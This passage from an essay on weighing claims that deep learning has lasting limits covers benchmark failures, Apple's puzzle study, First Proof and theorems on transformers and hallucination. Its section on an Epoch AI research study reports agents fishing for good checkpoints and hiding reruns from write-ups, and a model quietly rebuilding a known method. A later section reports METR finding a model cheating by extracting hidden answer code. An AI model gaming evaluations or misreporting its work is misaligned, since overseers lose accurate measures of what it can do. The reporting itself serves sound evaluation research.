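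Those earlier failures still matter because they showed that the problem was hard. Davidson includes early periods but gives them less weight. In one calculation he starts counting years for AGI in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. He weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, so the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 modern ones. A reader could do the same for a mathematical conjecture, counting each year of human work as some fraction of a year of work with AI.

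### When the chances change

Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that, given this chance, the trials are independent. Research doesn't meet these assumptions because later attempts build on earlier ones and use better models. Suppose the chance of success is 1% in the first year and doubles every year. There is a 72% chance that the first five years all end in failure. After five failures, Laplace's rule would put the chance for the sixth year at 1/7, or about 14%, although the true chance is 32%. Its estimate would fall with each further failure even as the true chance rose.

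Lists of claims have a similar problem. Deep learning tends to master the easiest tasks first, so the remaining claims are about harder tasks than those in the record. Progress may also be faster now than when people made the older claims. These two effects bias a simple count in opposite directions, and the count can't show which is larger.

Davidson concedes that constant chances are unrealistic, but thinks this matters less than it seems. He built a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set this model and the constant-chance model to give the same overall chance of success within 100 years. After about 50 years, their yearly chances differed by no more than a factor of two, because by then only one step might remain under the step-by-step model.

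This is a good defence for someone who has no idea how much work is left, but it fails for someone who knows. If a task needs three independent breakthroughs, and nobody has made any of them after 64 years, the plain rule gives each a 20% chance in the next 16 years and all three only 0.8%. If instead two of the three arrived last year, the chance should be much higher than a count of failed years implies. Measuring effort in compute corrects for some of the change in speed, but it doesn't account for knowledge of how much work is left.

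The rule is therefore best used when a reader has a short record and little other evidence. If scores on a relevant test have been rising steadily for years, it makes more sense to extend the trend. If success would need some visible earlier step, such as a robot that can handle the laboratory equipment, and nobody has taken it, the chance for the next few months is close to zero whatever the rule gives. For example, ruling out AGI before 2025 on the basis of current systems would have lowered Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. If a valid proof covers exactly the systems and conditions in the claim, the failure of other claims should not count against it, however many have failed.

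## What does a failure by today's models show?

A reader can start with a count of past claims, then weigh the evidence for the new one. For most claims that deep learning cannot do something, that evidence is a test that current models fail. Such failures deserve some weight, but usually less than they get, because models tend to fail a hard new test at first whether or not a later model will pass it.

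### How far one failure should move a belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a limit is lasting, meaning it will still hold at the claim's deadline, and an 80% chance that it is passing, meaning some model will overcome it before then. If the best current models fail a test, and that failure was 90% likely under a lasting limit and 70% likely under a passing one, the likelihood ratio is 9/7, or about 1.3. The odds of a lasting limit go from 1:4 to 9:28, which raises its probability from 20% to about 24%.

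Most of the argument should be about the 70%. People who design tests look for tasks that models can't yet do, because a test that every model passes can't help compare them. Critics choose their examples in much the same way. If a critic tries ten unrelated tasks, and models would have a 30% chance of failing each one even without a lasting limit, the chance of at least one failure is 97%. If a reader hears only that the critic found a failure, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.03, and the 20% barely changes.

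Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics problems, show how quickly new models can succeed where earlier ones failed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. Within months, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of that tier.

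Some failures are much more telling. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts again from a 20% belief:

| What the reader learns | Probability under a lasting limit | Probability under a passing limit | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best current models fail | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 24% |
| They fail even after strong elicitation | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
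| They fail on easy cases too | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Scores have stayed flat over three generations of models | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Systems of very different design make the same error | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |

Multiplying the last four ratios would count much of the evidence twice, because a model that fails on easy cases will nearly always fail on hard ones too, however well people prompt it. The product of 120, which would raise the 20% to 97%, is therefore too high.

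Flat scores are informative only if the test can measure partial progress. If a task takes twelve steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task 7% of the time. At 90% per step it completes 28%, and at 95% it completes 54%. A benchmark that marks only complete solutions can therefore stay near zero for several generations of models while they improve steadily.

An "easy" case should mean one that takes few steps and little knowledge, because tasks that people find easy, such as recognising a face, can be very hard to compute.

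Most of the systems that people compare have closely related designs. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games. Its staff went through the logs of two rival models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and separated the failure modes the models shared from those that only one had. A failure unique to one model probably comes from details of its training, which its developers may change in the next version. A shared failure is better evidence of a limit. But both are large language models trained on a great deal of similar text, so the evidence applies more to language models than to deep learning in general.

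### Elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, using prompts, tools, time or further training. A failure that nobody has tried hard to overcome may be as easy to overcome as the early failures on Taelin's token puzzle.

The third round of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, gives an idea of how much elicitation can add. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems on its own, for $36. ProofCouncil, a system academics built around the same model and several others, solved nine, for $1,888. Someone who tested only the bare model would have recorded three failures, even though models already on the market could solve at least two of those problems.

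A failure counts for more when it persists after researchers have tried to elicit the ability. Epoch AI had agents play the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, in which they kept their own notes over ten playthroughs. The researchers then gave them all the tactical and strategic advice that an experienced player could think of. With this advice, the agents achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, and all stayed well below the expert human score of 20. The advice supplied part of the strategy, so failing with it shows more than failing without it. Poor note-taking can't easily explain this failure, although the next generation of models may still overcome it.

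### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most widely discussed failure of recent years comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the answers. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, but models scored lower, possibly because their training data included some of the 2024 answers.

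They chose four puzzles, each with a size, N, that they could raise one step at a time:

| Puzzle | Task | N | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another of three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | Discs | 2ᴺ − 1, so 255 for eight |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving backward | Checkers of each color | (N+1)² − 1, so 24 for four |
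| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Pairs | 11 for three |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The models had to write out every move without code or other tools, and a simulator checked each move. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller DeepSeek model.

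On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better. Past a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero for both. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were well below their token limit.

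In a further experiment, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi still collapsed at about the same size. They found this surprising because working out a method should take far more computation than following one. They were also puzzled that Claude was almost perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disc tower but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They suggested that River Crossing was rare in the models' training data because the web contains few examples of it.

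In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the result "pretty devastating" and took it as support for an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but break down outside it. He noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and concluded that models like Claude or o3 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence. But he limited the conclusion to language models and said it did not mean that deep learning was dead.

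Marcus also admitted that the argument has a weakness, because many people go wrong with eight discs too. He answered that general AI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it changes what the puzzle tests. If the standard is reliability, a model that writes a short program and runs it should pass. Marcus replied that models don't write code reliably either. Mirzadeh gave him a better answer to the human comparison, pointing to the experiment in which the models were given the algorithm. Mirzadeh was less concerned about the models' limits than about their working, which did not look logical.

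### The critics and Apple's revisions

A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Lawsen made three main points:

- A full solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a model with 64,000 tokens runs out of room at 12 or 13 discs. Models also stop early on purpose. One wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".
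- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The researchers had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles.
- Asked for a program that prints the moves, models did very well even with 15 discs. Lawsen tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which the Apple team had not tested, but could afford only a few trials.

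In a revision, the Apple researchers dropped Hanoi towers of more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also repeated the experiment in which they gave the models the algorithm, this time with Checker Jumping, because the models might have known the Hanoi algorithm too well for a reminder to help. The result was the same.

The criticism about impossible puzzles was correct, but it doesn't explain the failure at three pairs. The point about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that eight discs take about 2,550 tokens and concedes that this is far below the limit. Deliberate shortening doesn't explain the failures at that size either, because in the simulator, models typically made a wrong move after about 40 of the 255 required.

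A simpler explanation for much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is that longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets 99% of moves right will finish the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time, the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle almost never, although it is no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues tested something close to this by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token, and the collapse remained. But that removes only the randomness in the model's choices, and a model can make mistakes without it. Still, a constant error rate explains neither the early failures on River Crossing nor the shorter working on harder puzzles.

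Results with later models and methods suggest that the limit was temporary. Commenters on Marcus's post reported correct solutions for eight discs from Gemini 2.5 Flash and for nine from an OpenAI model, though these were single successes and one commenter got different results at busy times. In November 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant built a system around a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, that completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc tower without an error. They gave the model the current position and a rule for choosing the next move, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote over repeated answers. Ordinary software passed the position from one step to the next, so the result doesn't refute a claim about a model working alone, but it does show that a language model can follow a supplied algorithm when the work is arranged this way.

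Lawsen's programs are good evidence that a system with a code interpreter can solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but they are poor evidence of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the training data probably contain standard programs for these puzzles.

The Apple results therefore show fairly well that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred exact steps in one go. The models also failed on a short puzzle, which is one of the stronger signs in the table of a lasting limit on reasoning. But all the models were of one broad kind, none had access to tools, and the reasoning versions could already solve harder puzzles than the ordinary ones, so the newest training method had moved the limit. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair, which raises a 20% belief in a lasting limit to 33%.

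### Can AI rediscover a training method?

A more recent failure concerns research instead of puzzles. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study that tested whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to try to beat a strong existing method by thinking up ideas, programming them, running experiments and deciding what to try next.

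On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training and part of the gain came from outside the permitted task. After correcting for both, the researchers credited it with 15%, which it seems to have achieved by copying older methods. In the longer report of the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which the summary counts as no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a good score by chance. The best of 20 runs of a useless method will, on average, score almost two standard deviations above the method's true score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

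Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, came out before the researchers had finished. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did any model the researchers gave the paper to. So besides lacking ideas, the agents struggled to make a known idea work.

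This failure is strong evidence against the claim that AI could already do such research unaided in October 2026. Someone who gave even odds that agents would manage it by the end of the year, and who thought a failure in this study was 95% likely if they would not and 20% likely if they would, should now be 83% confident that they would not. The study is much weaker evidence that they never will. If a failure in 2026 was 97% likely under a lasting limit and 80% likely under one that will be overcome by 2031, someone who gave the lasting limit a 20% chance should raise that only to 23%. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and think recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier.

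The comparison was also demanding, because the researchers chose a paper whose method had worked. Many human projects produce nothing as good, so a competent human team with the same budget might also have failed to match it. A single technique is also a small sample. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds two case studies, in which agents took on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. Failures on three projects are better evidence about today's models than a failure on one, but they don't yet show a trend, because nobody has run the same studies on several generations of models.

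### First Proof, from February to October

First Proof does allow a rough comparison of this kind. Mathematicians set it up to test whether AI could solve problems from their own research whose solutions they had not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, entrants ran their own systems on ten problems. The results were hard to interpret. Experts soon doubted several proofs that had looked credible, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some were nearly impossible to check. According to the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, some entries also seemed to come from week-long conversations with mathematicians, which the rules forbade.

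For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves, had human referees check every answer, and turned down offers to test the most advanced internal model. Nature's 12 June article, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), reported a best score of six out of ten. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best score at "six or seven", depending on what counts as basically right.

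First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which each system had 24 hours and one attempt per question, with no human input. About 30 referees marked the answers without knowing where they came from, and wrong answers lost points. In October the best system solved nine of the ten problems, and each was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model both solved two more problems than in the second round, at lower cost.

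The rise from seven to nine is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because each round used only ten problems, all of them new. A system with a constant 80% chance of solving each problem would score seven or lower 32% of the time and nine or higher 38% of the time. ProofCouncil also uses OpenAI's model, so the two gains are not independent. The scores do rule out one reading of June's headline, that systems of this kind were stuck far below the level needed to solve research problems.

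Someone who followed only the fifth entrant would have drawn the opposite conclusion. It used the open-weight model Kimi K3, spent about $2,000, and made major errors in every answer, though other systems solved all ten problems that same week. "AI failed" can therefore mean that one model failed, and the reader should find out which. Some weaknesses have also lasted longer than others. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and explanations were still generally poor, so a claim that deep learning cannot write mathematics clearly would have held up better in October than a claim that it cannot produce proofs. The next round is due in January 2027.

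### When a success misleads

The opposite mistake is to treat every success as proof of an ability. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch task came largely from knowing the answer, and mathematicians contributed an unknown amount to some of February's First Proof entries. Other successes come from cheating. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

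The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce the problems their models solve but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He also objected that costs and human guidance often stay hidden, and that part of a solution may already be in the literature. When OpenAI released 372 results in October, it did give the total number of problems tried, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put at about 4,000, a success rate of 9%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, and it published its prompts for only ten.

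Adamczewski and Bloom instead fixed their list beforehand. They gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the collection associated with Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These figures are consistent with OpenAI's. Hundreds of solved problems refute the claim that AI cannot solve open problems, while the low rates show that nobody could yet pick an open problem and expect AI to solve it. Failing with a $300 budget also doesn't show that a system would fail with $3,000.

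A success can also be real but narrow. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### A checklist for reading a failure

- Find out which model failed, when, and whether a better one was available.
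- Ask how many tasks the critic tried before finding this one.
- Check that the task has a solution and that the model had room to write it down.
- Ask how strong the elicitation was, including whether the model had tools and several attempts.
- See where the first error comes, and whether short and simple cases fail too.
- Compare partial scores over at least three generations of models.
- Look for the same error in systems with different designs and training.
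- Write down how likely the failure was under a lasting limit and under a passing one, and divide.
- Be equally strict with a success. Ask whether the answer could have leaked, how much people helped, how many attempts failed, and whether the system can also do a similar task that nobody had prepared it for.

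## How much should an argument from how the system works count?

A failed test doesn't show whether the next model will fail too. People who expect the failure to last often give a mechanistic argument, which derives a limit from the way engineers build or train a system. Some of these arguments are theorems, others are informal accounts of why something must go wrong, and a few lead to testable predictions. Even a proof can establish something very different from the claim that people use it to defend.

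### A theorem about self-attention

A transformer processes text by self-attention. At each position in the text, the network takes a weighted average of the contents of the other positions. It repeats this in a fixed number of layers, each with several attention mechanisms, or heads, that work in parallel.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that self-attention models have trouble with two simple problems. One is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The other is deciding whether a string of round and square brackets closes properly, as ([]) does and ([)] doesn't. Both matter for language and logic, because nested clauses work like brackets and a chain of "nots" cancels out only if their number is even.

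The proof assumes that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed however long the input is, and that the network answers as soon as it has read the input. Under those assumptions, changing one earlier symbol in an input of length n changes the network's final state by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, but in a long string it barely changes the final state, so as strings grow, the network's predictions end up no better than chance.

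Hahn concludes that any given transformer of this kind fails on long enough inputs, but the theorem doesn't give a specific length. For any maximum length, one can build a transformer that gets every input up to that length right, although it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights. Hahn wrote that the results are not necessarily conclusive evidence of practical limits, and pointed out that people also struggle with nested clauses, as in "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped".

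The popular claim that transformers cannot reason follows from the theorem only with two further assumptions. The first is that useful reasoning involves inputs long enough for the theorem's limit to matter, which nobody has shown. The second is that the model never writes out intermediate work, which is false of reasoning models and agents.

### What changes when the model can write

A model that can write intermediate steps can compute parity easily. For the string 1101, it writes "odd" after the first 1, "even" after the second, "even" after the 0 and "odd" after the last 1. Each step depends only on the previous step and the next symbol, so the model never has to process the whole string at once. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

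Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write for an input of length n:

| Steps allowed | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n (20 for a million symbols) | At most slightly more |
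| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading of the input, including parity |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs of added power assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual design. They show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical. Several of the limits also depend on unproved conjectures. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The survey of related work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists limits that vary with how precisely the network stores its numbers.

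Hahn's theorem is therefore compatible with the success of reasoning models. It also doesn't support Victor Taelin's claim about long symbolic manipulation, because his contest let the model write out its working, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that nobody can eliminate it. They count any computer program that answers every question as a language model, and assume that each question has exactly one correct answer. They say a model hallucinates if it gets even one question wrong.

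The proof uses a method called diagonalisation, which starts by numbering all the models and all the questions. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

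The proof is valid, but its "truth" is a list of answers that it constructs to contradict the models. Nothing shows that facts about birthdays or chemistry follow that pattern. The theorem also applies to every other kind of program, including the symbolic systems that some critics would use instead. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and that their most general theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside knowledge or use tools. They still conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the proof as a reason why scaling must reach a limit, and describe models free of hallucination as "mathematically impossible".

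A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely fail in practice. For example, it might answer every question of up to a million characters correctly and fail on all longer ones, which hardly anybody will ever ask. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a setting like that of Xu and colleagues, good enough training can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even though the set of failures remains infinite. Their guarantee requires enough data of sufficient quality, which developers may not have. But it shows that diagonalisation can't explain why today's models make things up as often as they do.

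*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative result. It concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text, and arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays, which a model can't work out from any pattern. To estimate how many such facts are missing from a model's training data, the paper uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample that appears exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

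The exact bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a perfectly calibrated model with s at 20%, the bound is 18% if N is 100 million but only 8% if N is one million.

This theorem bounds the average error on a recognisable kind of question, so it explains errors that users see. But Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", and give the counterexample of a program with a database and a calculator that answers what it can and otherwise replies "I don't know". They blame the persistence of hallucination after further training largely on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise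 a model's score but not lower it. Test designers could instead tell models to answer only if they are more than 90% confident, and deduct nine points for each error. If Kalai and colleagues are right, part of the problem comes from scoring rules that people can change.

Definitions of hallucination also vary. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala treats a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the documents the training data come from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. A model that never hallucinated could therefore never discover anything, so a proof that models must hallucinate would hardly count against them.

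### Do errors compound?

The best-known informal argument comes from Yann LeCun. Let e be the probability that any one token a model writes takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a probability e of making an answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never is. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes slides that give this formula with the condition "assuming independence of errors". In a thread reproduced on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), LeCun added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

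Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its conditions. The argument requires that errors be independent and that they be unrecoverable, so that one bad token ruins everything after it. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who suggested that models might correct themselves.

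Recovering from errors can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, the model gets a share e = 1% of them wrong, and a checker catches a share c of the errors and makes the model try again. If the checker never rejects a correct step, the chance that an accepted step is wrong is e(1 − c)/(1 − ec). Without a checker, the model gets every step right 0.004% of the time. A checker that catches half the errors raises this only to 0.6%, but one that catches 99.9% raises it to 99%.

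Aaronson puts the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 17.4 million lines. Even if each line were a single token, LeCun's formula would require an error rate below one in 25 million for an even chance of a flawless proof. Claude didn't need to be nearly that accurate, because Lean could reject a faulty step and Claude could try again. The argument still mostly holds for long tasks in which nobody can tell a good step from a bad one until the end. Half-reliable checking barely helps there, as the 0.6% shows. The argument therefore supports only a claim about language models doing unchecked work.

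### Is there enough data in text?

LeCun's newer argument is about training data. A Chinese news report, Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives the arithmetic from an interview published in November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, or very roughly 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes per second to the brain, which makes 115 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun infers that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and that systems have to learn to understand the physical world.

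The arithmetic is right, but if the two amounts are about equal, the model isn't short of data compared with the child. The conclusion therefore also requires that text leave out something essential, which counting bytes can't establish. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can use, since one moment of vision is usually almost the same as the last. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence. LeCun could fairly reply that they learn about the physical world by touch and movement, but that argument doesn't rely on the optic nerve calculation.

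The conclusion is also limited to systems trained on text alone. Many current models learn from images too, and from rewards for good results. In a debate reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind answered LeCun by pointing to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data. This is good evidence that models can learn more than imitation from text, but it doesn't show that a robot could learn from text how to load a dishwasher. A testable version of LeCun's claim would specify a physical task, a standard for success and a date.

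LeCun has committed his career to his view. Brown University (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop "world models", which learn from video, audio and other sensory data. The investment shows that he is sincere, but it also gives him a stake in being right, so it hardly changes how much we should believe his argument.

### Impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that people are born with a language faculty that lets them learn only certain kinds of language. Human grammars work on phrases nested inside phrases, and none has a rule such as "put the negation at the end if the number of words is odd". In a 2023 essay, he argued that language models lack this faculty and so cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. If so, they should learn both about equally well, and researchers have tested this prediction.

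Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English, and found the models did worse as the languages became less natural. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, ran a similar experiment with two alterations. One reversed the words of every sentence, and the other put "not" at the end of sentences with an odd number of words and at the beginning of the rest. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text strictly in order. The table gives each network's final loss on the altered languages divided by its loss on normal English. Loss measures how badly a network predicts the next token, so a figure above 1 means the altered language was harder.

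| Network and training text | Reversed sentences | "Not" placed by word count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 10,000 simple sentences | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| GPT-2 small, BabyLM (about 100 million words) | 1.26 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, either text | Little difference | Little difference |

The figures for reversed sentences count against Chomsky's prediction. Reversing a sentence loses no information, so an ideal predictor would do equally well in either direction, and the gap must come from the network. But Wang and Ma trained each network only once per language, so they can't say how much of any difference is due to chance. The rule based on counting words is closest to Chomsky's idea of an impossible language, and on the larger text it made no real difference. The LSTM results already fit his prediction. Wang and Ma expect that much larger models could learn impossible languages by sheer memory. If they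 are right, the prediction may be wrong for GPT-2 but right for the models people use now.

A learner that masters English and also languages no child could learn has fewer limits than a child, so learning those languages would not show that these models lack some ability. Chomsky also concludes that a system without an inborn language faculty can never have true intelligence, but that claim doesn't lead to any test, and Wang and Ma call it unfalsifiable. The experiments are therefore useful evidence about how networks learn, but they should barely change anyone's estimate of what networks will be able to do.

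### Four questions to ask

The same few weaknesses recur in these arguments, so a reader can check a new one by asking:

- Does it cover the system that people actually build, with its tools, written steps and further training?
- Does it rule out things that such systems have already done?
- Would it rule out the same things for humans?
- Does it limit how a system does on average, or only in the worst case?

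The AI researcher Walid Saba's argument that AI can never replace programmers fails on almost every count. His BLOG@CACM post, *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, claims that replacing them is logically impossible. Saba argues that an AI that writes a program has to test it, but the test might run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Using a second program to test the first raises the same problem, and so on without end.

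Human programmers can't solve the halting problem either, but they still write working software. They stop a test that takes too long, or write programs simple enough to prove when they will stop. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any possible program will stop, and programmers don't need one. AI agents have already done what the argument rules out, for example in the two case studies on unpublished papers.

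| Argument | Covers systems in use? | Rules out things already done? | Rules them out for humans? | Average or worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention can't compute parity | Only if the model answers at once | No, unless stretched to "can't reason" | People also fail at a glance | Average, but only for very long inputs |
| Hallucination by diagonalisation | Not models with outside knowledge | No, since no system is always right | Yes, if a program could simulate a brain | Worst |
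| Hallucination of rare facts | Base models only | No | No, people can admit ignorance | Average |
| Compounding errors | Only without checking or correction | Yes, such as very long proofs | Yes, people speak one word at a time | Average, if errors are independent |
| Too little data in text | Only models trained on text alone | Unclear, since it names no task | People blind from birth are a problem for it | Neither |
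| Programming and the halting problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worst |

The quickest question to apply is whether the argument also covers humans. Kalai and colleagues use it to dispute the idea that models err because they predict one word at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. A limit that humans share may still be real, but it can't show that AI will fail where people succeed. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims to prove a limit for every sufficiently expressive finite system of rules, from AI to legal systems, which would give no reason to expect less of AI than of legal systems.

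### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an argument that seems to pass all four tests may contain an unnoticed mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a safety report gives the chance of disaster as one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that it isn't, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster in that case, the total chance of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

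Their formula applies equally well to a limit claim:

P(claim) = P(claim if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(claim if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

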